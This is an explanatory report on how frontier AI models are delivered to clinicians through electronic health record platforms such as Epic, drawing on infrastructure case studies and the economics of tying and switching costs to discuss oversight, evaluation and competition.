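# How established software platforms deliver frontier AI models, and the effects on oversight, evaluation and competition

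## How a frontier model reaches users through software they already have

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each runs its own public chat app. Many people instead encounter a frontier model without looking for an AI product, because their employer or the company behind the software added one to a program they already used every day. It may appear as a button in the word processor at work, a phone feature, or a paragraph of text in a patient's record.

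An incumbent platform is widely installed software that other products must connect to in order to reach its users. Examples include office suites, phone operating systems, messaging apps and the software that runs American hospitals. The evidence on hospital software is unusually good because one vendor holds a large part of the market, federal rules govern access to the data, and researchers have studied the AI features in daily clinical use.

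### Electronic health records, Epic and Oracle Health

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep patient records. Doctors use it to write notes, order tests, prescribe drugs and read results, and billing staff work from the same record. An AI tool that needs a patient's history has to get it from the EHR. A tool that puts its output in the record needs write access, which is permission to change records or place orders as well as read.

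Epic Systems, a private company, is the largest vendor of electronic health record (EHR) software in the United States. It has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic says more than 325 million patients have a record in its software. Its best-known rival is Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

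### The parties in the chain

Up to five parties stand between a trained model and the person who reads its output. The developer usually sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

| Party | Example | What it supplies | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | The trained model | Which versions exist, how they behave by default, when they retire |
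| Cloud host | Microsoft | The computers that run the model | Which models it offers, where the data go, whether the service stays up |
| Platform vendor | Epic | The record software, its screens and its data connections | The design of its own AI features, and the technical terms on which other companies connect |
| Deploying organisation | A hospital | Patient data, staff, money | Whether to switch a feature on, and for whom |
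| User | A doctor or nurse | The request and the clinical judgement | Whether to use, correct or ignore the output |

Health records software was an early example of this chain. Microsoft (2023) announced that Epic's software would include Azure OpenAI Service, the part of Microsoft's cloud that runs OpenAI's models. One of the first planned uses was to let hospital managers query their data in plain language through SlicerDicer, Epic's reporting tool. OpenAI made the model and Microsoft ran it, but hospital staff would see only Epic's software.

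The platform vendor decides much of what a clinician receives from a model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes Epic's built-in summariser at UC San Diego Health, which ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Clinicians picked notes from a list, and the tool sent them to the model with the same prompt (written instruction) every time. It covered only hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient notes. Input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words. A different prompt or a wider choice of notes would have produced a different summary from the same model.

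Users may not know which model they are using. In November 2024, NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, turned on an Epic summary tool for 22 volunteer clinicians from nine specialties. According to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, they could not directly see which version of GPT-4 was running. Epic's documentation at the time suggested it was GPT-4-turbo, a later release than the one used in San Diego.

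A hospital's main power is to decide who gets a feature and under what rules. At BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis, Epic's AI drafts replies to patients' messages, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each draft before anything is sent, according to WashU IT. Epic has also begun to let hospitals change the features. Its Agent Factory lets a hospital use one of about 120 ready-made AI features as is, adapt it with local material such as a visitor guide, or build its own without writing code, Fierce Healthcare reported. Early adopters have Agent Factory now, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027.

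One company can fill more than one of these positions. Epic is training its own model, Curiosity, on Cosmos, its pooled database of patient records. The model will forecast events such as readmission or stroke, and Epic intends to ship it inside its EHR in March 2027. Epic will be both the model developer and the platform vendor for those forecasts.

### Three routes to the same summary

A model can reach clinicians through a native feature, which the platform vendor builds and sells as part of its own product. It can also reach them through a third-party tool, which another company designs but clinicians open within the platform's screens. Or it can come in a standalone tool, which clinicians open outside the platform, even if the tool can read the platform's data.

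One task shows the differences most clearly. Before a visit, a doctor needs to know what has happened to the patient since the last one, and that information may be scattered across discharge summaries, specialists' letters, laboratory results and messages. Ambience Healthcare (2025), which sells AI for clinical documentation, cites a study of EHR usage logs in which outpatient doctors spent about 16 minutes per patient in the record, including roughly five reviewing the chart. Ambience has a commercial reason to choose a large figure, but every vendor described here is trying to shorten chart review.

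Art is Epic's built-in assistant for clinicians, and its Insights function summarizes the chart to help them prepare for a visit. At NYU Langone, the earlier Epic tool displayed its summaries as soon as a clinician opened the chart, without a separate program or second sign-in. Epic reported early in 2026 that clinicians used Insights more than 16 million times a month, and that kind of convenience probably explains part of this use. Epic also has the widest choice of data. *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, outlined plans for Art that year, including a search across notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. At Ochsner Health in Louisiana, Epic is also trying out a feature in which Emmie, its assistant for patients, questions the patient before the visit and then works with Art to produce a list of topics for the doctor.

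It is hard for outsiders to tell which model now writes Art's summaries. Epic's public page *Artificial Intelligence* mentions "state-of-the-art language models, like GPT-4" and names no other model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the page is weak evidence of which model Epic uses today.

Ambience, a third-party vendor, launched a competing summary at St. Luke's Health System in Idaho in June 2025, under the name Patient Summary (later Patient Recap). Every night, the software processes the patient's Epic chart and records from other hospitals that arrive through Care Everywhere, Epic's exchange network. It goes back over 18 months of history and reduces each encounter to two or three bullet points with links to the source notes. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that clinicians at Onvida Health, an Arizona system, get this summary inside Epic.

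Abridge, a larger company in the same business, offers a similar product. Its Pre-Visit Summaries open with the patient's history, active problems and recent changes, then list earlier encounters in order. In *Now in Practice* (2026), Abridge promises a link from every detail to its source in the chart. Abridge built its product into Epic's software through Workshop, an Epic programme for developing products jointly with outside companies. Abridge announced that, under this arrangement, clinicians could record a visit in Haiku, Epic's phone app, and find the draft note in the patient's chart on the desktop.

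Ambience and Abridge design their own summaries, which compete with the one Epic sells. A hospital unhappy with Epic's version can buy one of theirs, but both companies still depend on Epic for the chart they summarise and the screen where the summary appears.

OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, a standalone version of ChatGPT that hospitals buy for their clinicians, researchers and administrators. It includes access controls and an activity log. OpenAI will also sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law (HIPAA) requires before an outside company handles patient data on a hospital's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the agreement covers only listed functions. The product's "improved memory", for example, is off by default, and staff who turn it on must keep patient information out of it. A doctor preparing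 for a visit can open ChatGPT and ask what has changed since the patient was last seen. Since September, ChatGPT has been able to answer with a summary that points back to the chart.

### How the OpenAI–Epic connection works

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, with UCSF Health in San Francisco as a pilot partner (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*). ChatGPT can use the connection to retrieve clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results, though the exact data available depends on how each hospital has configured Epic.

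The data travel over FHIR, the standard format and interface that US health software uses to exchange patient information. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot update the record, place an order or message a patient. It can open only the charts that the clinician's own Epic account can open.

Nobody can turn the connection on alone. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* sets out the sequence:

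1. OpenAI gives the hospital the identifiers for its app. The hospital's Epic team uses them to find the app in Epic Downloads, Epic's catalogue, and requests it there.
2. OpenAI approves the request. The Epic team then downloads the app, enables it, and confirms that the necessary FHIR connections are open.
3. The administrator of the hospital's ChatGPT workspace creates a plugin, enters the web address of the hospital's FHIR server, chooses which staff roles may use it, and publishes it.
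4. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account.

OpenAI tells hospitals to go through all of this first in a test environment with synthetic patients. A doctor with an individual ChatGPT account cannot use the connection.

ChatGPT can also appear within the EHR's own layout, in what OpenAI calls "supported deployments", so that the clinician never leaves the chart. OpenAI does not specify in its announcement which deployments qualify. In hospitals that set it up this way, ChatGPT is in practice no longer a standalone tool but a third-party tool inside the platform, alongside Ambience and Abridge. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* confirmed that ChatGPT still writes nothing back to the EHR. Abridge's draft notes, by contrast, go into the chart.

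Heymann (2026), an executive at the market-research firm Galen Growth, thinks Epic almost certainly did not have to agree to any of this. Heymann infers this because the read-only FHIR access and sign-in procedure match the standard path open to any outside developer, and Epic had made no public comment. OpenAI's setup instructions are consistent with that inference, since the approvals they describe come from OpenAI and the hospital. Still, every step runs through a catalogue, sign-in page or FHIR server that Epic built. Heymann also describes OpenAI as the third or fourth company to offer this kind of product, after Epic, Ambience and Abridge, whose tools can act on what they find in a chart. That comparison relies on the vendors' own descriptions.

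A hospital with enough engineers can bypass some of the intermediaries between it and the model. Stanford governs its own platform, ChatEHR, which Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* describes as independent of any one vendor. The platform puts the whole patient record in the model's input, whereas the early Epic tool in San Diego took a few notes. About 40% of its use comes through an interface inside the EHR and the rest through automated jobs, such as screening lists of patients with a fixed prompt. Stanford does the design work that Epic or Ambience does elsewhere, but it still depends on the EHR for the data and, for that 40% of use, for the interface.

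### Who made the model, and who controls the channel

OpenAI's models have reached users by all three routes. Epic's summariser ran on GPT-4 in San Diego and New York. OpenAI names Abridge and Ambience among the companies that build on its API. Ambience also offers Chart Chat, a question-and-answer companion to its summary. *With Chart Chat, Ambience aims to unlock AI 'magic'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that it uses OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on graded answers. OpenAI's investment fund also backs Ambience. OpenAI now sells directly to hospitals as well, through ChatGPT for Healthcare, competing with its own customers.

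A hospital can use more than one route. In Healthcare IT News' *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair*, the chief information officer of Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles described looking for solutions within existing platforms where possible. The hospital uses Epic for its electronic health records. OpenAI also lists Cedars-Sinai as a launch partner for ChatGPT for Healthcare. A doctor at such a hospital could in principle read two summaries of the same patient, both from OpenAI models, that differ because different companies chose which notes to include and wrote the prompts.

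Who made the model and who controls the channel are separate questions that matter at different times. If OpenAI retires a model version, every product that relies on it, including Epic's, has to change. If Epic changes what its data connections provide, Ambience and ChatGPT lose or gain information, but Art, which works inside the record, may be unaffected. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy, the fault could lie in the model, the prompt, the selection of notes or the record itself, and there may be no party in the chain that sees all four.

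That last case raises the question of oversight, meaning who can notice a failure once a model is in use and who has the power to correct or withdraw the product. A hospital can switch a feature off, but it may not be able to find out what went wrong if its clinicians cannot see which version of the model is running.

These features are also hard for outsiders to evaluate. A researcher can test a bare model through the developer's API, but the San Diego summariser combined GPT-4 with a specific prompt, a selection of notes and a length limit. To judge it, a tester needs to try the feature as users receive it, which for a feature inside an EHR normally means working with a hospital that has it. For its Epic connection, OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, but OpenAI also sells the product.

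The competition question is whether Epic's position lets it decide which AI products hospitals use, or whether rivals with a better summary can still win the sale. Epic supplies the data and the screen to companies that compete with Art, its own AI product. Unlike those companies, Epic already has a place in the chart before the doctor chooses an AI product.

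## What case studies of installed systems show about adding new technology

Epic has its place in the chart because hospitals spent decades buying its software, moving their records into it and arranging their work around it. Sociologists and historians study this kind of accumulation as infrastructure, a term they apply to filing systems and software as well as to pipes and railways. Much of their evidence is ethnographic, gathered by watching people work and interviewing them over months or years. Most of the rest comes from archives.

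### A system that biologists liked and did not use

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It examines the Worm Community System, which computer scientists built for some 1,400 biologists working on the nematode *C. elegans*. The software linked a genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and the community's newsletter, and its designers consulted biologists throughout. Star and Ruhleder, the project's ethnographers, visited 25 laboratories over about three years and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists. Although most said they liked the system, most had not signed on.

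Biologists ran into problems before they could use the software. It ran best on a Sun workstation under the Unix operating system, but many of them used Macs. A laboratory had to buy the right computer, choose the right version of a windowing program and find a network address printed in one issue of the newsletter. The campus computer centre might refuse to service the machine. One group shared a server with plant geneticists upstairs and could use it only in the evenings and at weekends. A graduate student recalled a colleague who needed three months to get something to print. Many biologists turned instead to Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for browsing the internet that did less but were easier to access.

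Star and Ruhleder call a missing network address a first-order problem, because information or money will fix it. Buying a Sun workstation in a department full of Macs creates a second-order problem, because a purchase that is sound in itself doesn't fit with what surrounds it. Whether the software should favour ease of use or scientific power is a third-order question, which more money won't settle. A hospital connecting ChatGPT to Epic faces all three kinds of problem. Its Epic team can work through OpenAI's setup list in order. If the hospital already pays for Epic's own assistant, it also has to train staff on two products and explain why their summaries differ. Doctors will also keep disagreeing about how much a good summary should leave out.

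A laboratory's resources did not determine whether it used the worm system. One of the poorest laboratories, still running outdated IBM PCs, used the system actively and had built its own databases.

Star and Ruhleder drew eight properties of infrastructure from this work. They treat infrastructure as a relation between people and a technology. Household pipes, for example, are in the background for a cook but are what a plumber works on.

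| Property | Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures and arrangements | Billing, drug orders and laboratory results all run through the record |
| Transparency | People do not have to assemble it afresh for each task | A doctor opens a chart without thinking about the database |
| Reach | It extends beyond one event or one site | The record spans many clinics and years |
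| Learned as part of membership | Newcomers pick it up as they join | New doctors train on the record in their first days |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes habits, and habits shape it | Note templates copy the way doctors present a case, and doctors then write to fit the template |
| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other tools in a standard way | Outside software reads the chart through FHIR |
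| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what came before | An AI summary inherits gaps and errors in old notes |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | An outage sends the ward back to paper |

The installed base matters when a developer decides what text the model will read. Star and Ruhleder's example is optical fibre, which companies laid along old railway lines because the route was already there. A chart summary similarly depends on the notes already in the chart. Doctors wrote many of those notes partly to justify a bill or protect against a lawsuit, and they pasted some of the text from earlier notes. Epic's early summariser in San Diego could read only three kinds of note, so its summaries were subject to the limits of those three.

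The eighth property, breakdown, applies to a later step, monitoring the feature once it is running. Here the theory fits language models badly, because it describes failures that stop the work, and many of a language model's failures do not. Everyone on a ward notices when the server goes down. But a summary that leaves out a drug allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and the doctor who relies on it may have no reason to open the source note.

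### How American hospitals got their records

The share of non-federal acute-care hospitals in America with at least a basic electronic record rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Congress paid for much of this through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 stimulus law. Hospitals and doctors could claim bonuses from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, if they adopted certified software and showed "meaningful use" of it, for example by ordering drugs electronically. A doctor could collect up to $44,000 from Medicare or $63,750 from Medicaid, and hospitals often received several million dollars. Bonus payments began in 2011, and from 2015 Medicare paid less to those who had not complied.

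Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used hospitals that could not claim the money, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, as a comparison group in a 2017 study in *Health Affairs*. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The two groups differ in more than the subsidy, but the gap is large, and it is better evidence that the payments increased adoption than an ethnography could provide.

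Congress let subsidised hospitals buy from any company with certified software. The deadlines probably favoured companies that already had a complete product, since a hospital that wanted the full payment could not wait several years for a better one. The meaningful-use rules also shaped what the records contain, because vendors built screens and fields to satisfy them. AI tools now retrieve the entries staff made in those fields, along with the rest of the record.

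HITECH is also the first case showing that an installed base can be replaced. Paper charts were an installed base much older than any software, with their own forms, storerooms and clerks. Most American hospitals stopped using them as their main record within about seven years once the federal government paid them to switch.

### The first useful feature, and the next hundred

Hanseth and Lyytinen (2010), in *Design Theory for Dynamic Complexity in Information Infrastructures*, describe two problems in building a new network. The first is the bootstrap problem, in which the system has to meet its early users' needs directly because it cannot yet offer them the benefits of a large membership. If the system succeeds, it faces the adaptability problem, in which a design that suited the first users must cope with a scale and range of uses that nobody could specify in advance. They recommend starting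 with something simple and immediately useful that builds on what people already have, and allowing for growth by using separate modules that others can change or recombine.

The bootstrap problem helps explain why chart summaries were among the first generative features in patient records. A summary can help one doctor from the first day, even if no colleague uses it. The San Diego version, with its fixed prompt and short list of note types, was about as simple as such a tool could be. Those limits then led to the adaptability problem, because one prompt will not work well for both a kidney specialist who may want years of laboratory trends and an emergency physician who may want last week's discharge letter. Epic's Agent Factory, which lets hospitals adapt ready-made features or build their own, is the kind of modular solution Hanseth and Lyytinen recommend.

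An outside company such as OpenAI has a harder start because its product cannot help any clinician with a chart until the hospital has finished connecting it.

Hanseth and Lyytinen illustrate their rules with the history of the internet, perhaps the most successful infrastructure anyone has built. Networks that started simple, stayed modular and still failed would test the rules better. Until someone collects such cases, the rules are sensible advice but a weak basis for predicting which systems will succeed.

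### Gateways between systems

Incompatible systems often end up connected, with neither one replaced. *Understanding Infrastructure*, published in 2007 by Paul Edwards and colleagues, collects such histories and builds on the historian Thomas Hughes's work on electrification. In the pattern it describes, someone builds a local system, others copy and alter it elsewhere, and rival versions spread. One version rarely wins completely. More often, engineers devise a gateway, a technology or standard that lets unlike systems work together. In the early days of electric power, for example, dozens of systems competed, some using direct current and others alternating current. Power companies were able to join them using the rotary converter, a machine that converted one type of current into the other on a large scale.

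FHIR is the gateway when the model needs the patient's data. It gives an outside developer one format to learn, where previously each hospital or vendor might have required a separate connection. But it can be more limited than an electrical converter, which let customers use power much as if it had been generated in the right form. ChatGPT's FHIR connection to Epic is read-only, so ChatGPT can retrieve a medication list but cannot correct it.

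*Understanding Infrastructure* distinguishes generic gateways, which many communities share, from dedicated gateways, which are built for a particular pair of systems. It argues that large networks need generic ones. For patient records, however, a dedicated gateway can currently do more. Abridge's jointly developed connection to Epic can put a draft note in the chart, which ChatGPT's standard connection cannot do. A hospital comparing the two products would therefore be comparing their connections as well as their AI.

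The same history explains why early technical choices last. Once people rely on a system, they build local forms, scripts, job descriptions and training courses around it, and each small addition makes the system harder to change. Edwards and colleagues call this path dependence, a close relative of what economists call switching costs, and give IBM's rise in the 1950s as an example. IBM already had a large base of punch-card equipment in customers' offices, and historians credit its rise as much to the training and support it sold with its computers as to the machines.

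### Whose needs become the product

A vendor with hundreds of customers cannot build a separate product for each. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, at the University of Edinburgh, spent years inside software companies and at user meetings to see how vendors turn the needs of a few organisations into a product for many, a process they call generification.

*The Managed Prosumer* (Johnson, Mozaffar and colleagues, including Pollock and Williams, 2014) describes how vendors develop the large administrative software packages that companies and universities rely on. The vendor first picks pilot customers based on their market sector, reputation and willingness to take part. It interviews staff there, watches them work and compares what the sites ask for. It treats needs that recur across sites as high-value and makes them the core of the product. The vendor then invites a wider group to its headquarters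 to try an early version and explain how their requirements differ.

Customers quickly learn at these meetings that a request is more likely to succeed if other organisations share it, so they begin presenting their own habits as everyone's. The vendor sorts them into strategic, consultative and transactional customers, according to how much they are likely to engage in developing the product. Later it holds open sessions where any customer can comment on usability, but by then customers have almost no influence on the core functions. Only a layer of templates over a stable centre, the "generic kernel", remains adjustable. Even pilot sites can lose their early influence. Universities that helped develop one system had less and less control over it as the vendor turned to a wider market.

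For AI summaries in a patient record, generification happens when someone writes the prompt and decides which notes to include. Hospitals that test a summary early can report what it gets wrong, and the vendor has to judge which complaints are specific to one hospital. An academic hospital with many specialists may want a summary that would not suit a rural clinic. Epic's ready-made AI features look much like templates, and Epic still decides what a hospital may alter. Pollock and Karadedos (2004), in *University or Universality*, call the fully generic organisational product an "impossible dream", and a language model does not obviously make it possible. The model can easily produce a different summary for each specialty, but somebody still has to decide what each specialty needs.

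Johnson and colleagues also studied Habbo Hotel, an online game for teenagers, because it looked so unlike administrative software. Its developers first built it for themselves and their friends, and knew their users from playing with them. As the game grew to 15 million monthly users, they turned to surveys and automated analysis of behaviour. AI vendors similarly have little direct contact with most clinicians. Epic can count how often clinicians use its Insights summary, but it cannot tell from that count how many of the summaries were wrong.

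Customers can recover some influence by organising. A British user group for Oracle's software, which had been running for more than 25 years, began as the vendor's channel to its customers and became an independent body run by them. It could press a common demand that no single customer could have forced. But its members still disagreed, and Oracle could reply that customers in other countries did not share British needs.

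### Epic goes north

Rollouts in Denmark and Finland show how an American health record system has fared abroad. Denmark's took in 12 hospitals serving 2.6 million people in 2016 and 2017, according to Uppsala University, and Finland's began in the Helsinki region in 2018. Morten Hertzum, Gunnar Ellingsen and Åsa Cajander examined both in *Implementing Large-Scale Electronic Health Records* (2022), using user surveys, assessment reports, earlier research and material from the project partners. They found both still in trouble, five years after the first hospital went live in Denmark and three years after in Finland. In Denmark, critics had attacked the business case and how the regions carried it out.

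In Denmark, Epic's record software had to work with an older coding scheme. Danish hospitals record diagnoses and procedures in SKS, a national classification for statistics and billing, while much of Epic's decision support for diagnoses relies on SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary designed for clinical use. According to SNOMED International, the Danish project kept SKS as its main classification because billing and reporting depended on it. Epic's alerts therefore needed a translation between the two. Language models may loosen this constraint, since they can read "heart failure" in a free-text Danish note without any code. But a tool that selects patients by diagnosis, or files its output as structured data, still needs the codes.

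Norway's central region chose Epic for hospitals, municipalities and general practitioners together. Each GP clinic, as a private business, could decide whether to join, but the regional programme had the main say in how Epic would work. Ellingsen (2020) studied this negotiation while its outcome was still open, using interviews and public documents to examine how users' requirements change in response to a large record suite. For *Implementing EHR Suites*, Sand, Hertzum and colleagues later interviewed subject-matter experts and "super users", the staff who help colleagues with new software. In the interviewees' view, the programme had struggled to manage the configuration process. A hospital that switches on an AI summary has far fewer decisions to make than a region replacing its whole record system, but it too must decide which documents count, whose wording to use and who may change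 a default.

Norway's planners could learn from earlier cases in Denmark and Britain, where Cambridge University Hospitals had installed a £200 million Epic system in 2014. In *The Implementation of an Electronic Health Record*, Hertzum and Ellingsen (2019) compare Norway's preparations with experience in both countries and warn that even careful preparation may not prevent trouble.

These cases are good evidence of how problems arise. A researcher who sits in a configuration meeting can see a local need become a request, then a template, then a problem for someone else. The cases cannot establish how often Epic projects go badly, because researchers and journalists are drawn to the ones that do. They also cannot isolate an effect on prices or patient safety. The Nordic studies have no matched hospitals that kept their old record systems, so some of the distress might have followed any changeover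 of that size.

In *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams criticise research that examines one site at one moment, because technologies take shape in many places over many years. A visit in the first month after a system goes live would find confusion almost anywhere. The Danish evidence is more informative because the difficulties were still there after five years. The AI summarisers at San Diego and NYU Langone have not been studied for nearly as long, and the underlying model may change before a long study could finish.

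### Replacing VistA

If installed systems persist because so much depends on them, removing one should be slow and expensive. One test case is VistA, the record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system. VA programmers and clinicians began writing the software that became VistA around the end of the 1970s. Hospitals adapted it to their own work, and by the 2010s about 130 versions were running. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, counted three failed attempts to modernise or replace it after 2001.

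In June 2017 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decided to buy a commercial system from Cerner, now Oracle Health. The Defense Department had already chosen the same product, and the two departments hoped that one health record would follow a person from military service into veterans' care. VA signed a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion in May 2018. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020, and four more sites followed by the summer of 2022. In April 2023 VA stopped further rollouts after outages, complaints from staff and cases of patient harm. A joint VA and military centre near Chicago became the sixth site in March 2024. By then the Institute for Defense Analyses had estimated the full cost at $49.8 billion over 28 years. In 2025 VA planned to restart at 13 sites in 2026 and finish as early as 2031.

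This partly supports the theory, since six sites in six years is slow for a system with about 170 medical centres. But the Defense Department replaced its own older records system with the same Cerner product and finished in March 2024. It also began badly. In 2018 the Pentagon's testing office judged the new system neither effective nor suitable after trials at the first sites. The inertia of the installed base does not easily explain, on its own, why one department finished and the other stopped. The military probably benefited from its chain of command and from having clinicians who were less attached to their old software than VA's doctors, who had helped write theirs.

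A weakness of the theory is that its terms are loose enough to explain either success or failure afterwards. If VA had finished on time, a historian could have credited good gateways and a sensible first site. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to replace VistA could have learned from the infrastructure literature which difficulties to expect, but not whether the project would succeed.

American hospitals replaced paper with complete electronic records, and Denmark and the US military replaced older electronic systems with large commercial suites. In each case a public authority pushed for the change or paid for it, and the new system took over nearly all the work of the old one. An AI assistant that reads charts and drafts notes does only part of that work, so it is more likely to be added to the record system than to replace it. The worm biologists are a partial exception, since they chose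 general tools over a specialised system that did more, but they had never depended on the specialised system. A doctor might likewise prefer ChatGPT to a summariser built into the record system, but would still need that system to order a blood test.

Until VA finishes moving from VistA to Oracle's system, a company that wants to show an AI summary to every VA doctor has to connect its product to both.

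## Economic theory of bundling, switching costs and control of access

Connecting an outside product to a hospital's record system costs money, which counts against the product when the hospital compares it with an AI feature its record vendor already sells. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly for computers, operating systems and office software. They agree that a worse product can win, but disagree about how often a dominant company gains by helping it win.

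### The buyer's rule

Suppose a hospital wants one AI summary of the patient's chart. It can buy its record vendor's native feature or an outside tool. The outside tool is the better choice only if

*value of outside tool − its price − integration cost > value of native feature − its price*

Integration cost covers the engineers' time, legal work, security review and staff training that the native feature would not require.

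The figures in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. The native summary is worth 100 to the hospital and costs 20, which leaves a net benefit of 80. The outside summary is worth 130 and costs 35, plus 25 to connect it, which leaves 70. The hospital therefore buys the native summary, even though the outside one is better. If the integration cost falls to 10, the outside summary leaves 85 and the hospital buys it instead. The two options are equal when integration costs 15.

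Bundling can have a larger effect than integration cost. If the record vendor includes its native summary feature in the fee the hospital already pays, the hospital keeps the full 100. With the outside tool, it would keep only 95, even if connecting the tool cost nothing.

The outside company can cut its price to 24, which leaves the hospital a net benefit of 81 and wins the sale, provided the company can still pay for the model and the support staff. The record vendor can then cut its own price. Once both have gone as low as they can, the hospital buys whichever product has the greater value after subtracting the costs of supply and integration. If the native feature costs 10 to supply and the outside tool costs 20, the native feature wins by 90 to 85 when integration costs 25, but the outside tool wins by 100 to 90 when integration costs 10.

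It therefore matters where the 25 comes from. If all of it pays for unavoidable work, the native feature wins on merit. But if 15 of it comes from fees, delays or missing data connections that the record vendor could fix cheaply, the native feature wins because its owner made the alternative expensive. The hospital makes the same decision either way, so the sale alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

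The rule also depends on the hospital knowing what each product is worth. A hospital that has tested neither may choose on price and convenience, which both tend to favour the native feature.

### Why a monopolist might leave rivals alone

A company ties two products when it sells one only to customers who also take the other. American courts long treated tying as a way to extend a monopoly from one market into another. From the 1950s, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued in response that a monopolist can earn only one monopoly profit and can earn it without tying.

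*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) repeats an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of machine time and ten punch cards. Cards sell for 1 cent each on the open market, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere. If the owner instead requires the customer to buy the cards from the owner at 10 cents each, the cards use up the full dollar and the owner can charge nothing for the machine time. After spending 10 cents to supply the cards, the owner makes 90 cents, the same as when the customer buys them elsewhere.

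The argument favours outside companies even more when their product is better. Suppose one vendor has a monopoly on record systems, and a hospital values the record alone at 1,000. Integration costs 10, and competition keeps the price of the outside summary at its cost of 20. At those prices, the summary adds 100 to what the hospital would pay for the record, so the vendor can charge 1,100 without supplying a summary. If the vendor ties its own summary to the record, it can still charge only 1,100 but must spend 10 supplying the summary, so it earns less by shutting out the better product.

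Whinston proved that this result holds even if the market for the second product has few sellers and large fixed costs, as long as the monopolist's product is essential, meaning that nobody can use the second product without it. The monopolist can always set a high price for the essential product and a low price for its own version of the second product. If a rival then enters with a version customers prefer, the monopolist sells more of the essential product and loses nothing on the second.

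Applied to hospitals, the argument implies that Epic should welcome a better summary from Ambience or Abridge. Epic's programme for developing products jointly with outside companies fits that prediction. But the prediction holds only if Epic can raise the price of its record system when a better add-on appears. A long contract or a hospital's threat to move to Oracle Health could prevent that.

### When tying pays

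Whinston also analysed the case where the monopolist's product is not quite essential. If other companies sell a worse record system at cost, that limits what the leading vendor can charge for its own system. The vendor can then no longer collect all the extra value that a rival's add-on creates, so it may prefer that the rival leave the market.

Tying can achieve this if the rival has fixed costs to cover. A vendor that sells only a bundle makes no money on its record system unless the customer also takes the add-on, so it prices the bundle aggressively. The rival sells less, fails to cover its fixed costs and leaves the market. Whinston found that in this case the vendor gains from tying only if it commits to the bundle in advance, for instance by designing the products so that they do not work separately.

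A second exception arises when customers also use the add-on without the monopolist's product. Whinston's example is spare parts, which people who already own the machine still need. Denying a rival its sales to new customers may bankrupt it and leave the spare-parts market to the monopolist. AI for clinical notes has a similar second market in clinics that use other record systems. An AI company that lost every Epic hospital might be too small to keep serving those clinics. But Epic would gain from that company's exit only by selling the clinics its own AI, Art, which is part of Epic's software.

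A platform vendor may also tie products to protect the platform itself. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) describes a company that makes a superior add-on and may later enter the monopolist's main market, because owning both products would let it keep more of the value. Tying keeps the company out of the add-on market, which makes later entry into the main market less attractive. Carlton and Waldman use this to explain why Microsoft built its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. A successful rival browser might have grown into a substitute for the operating system. In a presentation for the US Justice Department, Waldman lists a related motive, which is to lower the chance of entry in several markets at once.

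An AI assistant that writes notes, places orders and handles bills is more likely to replace a record system than one that only reads charts. A vendor that fears being replaced would therefore guard write access more closely than read access. ChatGPT's read-only connection to Epic fits that pattern, but it equally fits a concern for patients, since a wrong order can do more harm than a wrong summary. Abridge's drafts go into Epic charts under a joint arrangement, which suggests that Epic does not see every outside company that writes to the record as a threat.

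Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, found a motive for tying that applies even when the platform is essential. In their two-period model, customers buy a platform and an add-on in the first period and may buy an upgraded add-on in the second. Without a tie, customers choose a rival's better add-on and later buy the upgrade from that rival, so the monopolist earns nothing after selling its platform. With a tie, the monopolist gives up some first-period profit but later sells the upgrades itself.

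That motive disappears if the monopolist rents out its products, because it can then collect its share by raising the platform's rent in the second period. When Carlton and Waldman add switching costs, tying can be profitable even under rental. A customer who has grown used to the rival's add-on values staying with it, and the monopolist cannot capture that value through its own prices. Much software is now sold by subscription, a form of rental, so the version with switching costs is more relevant to AI features.

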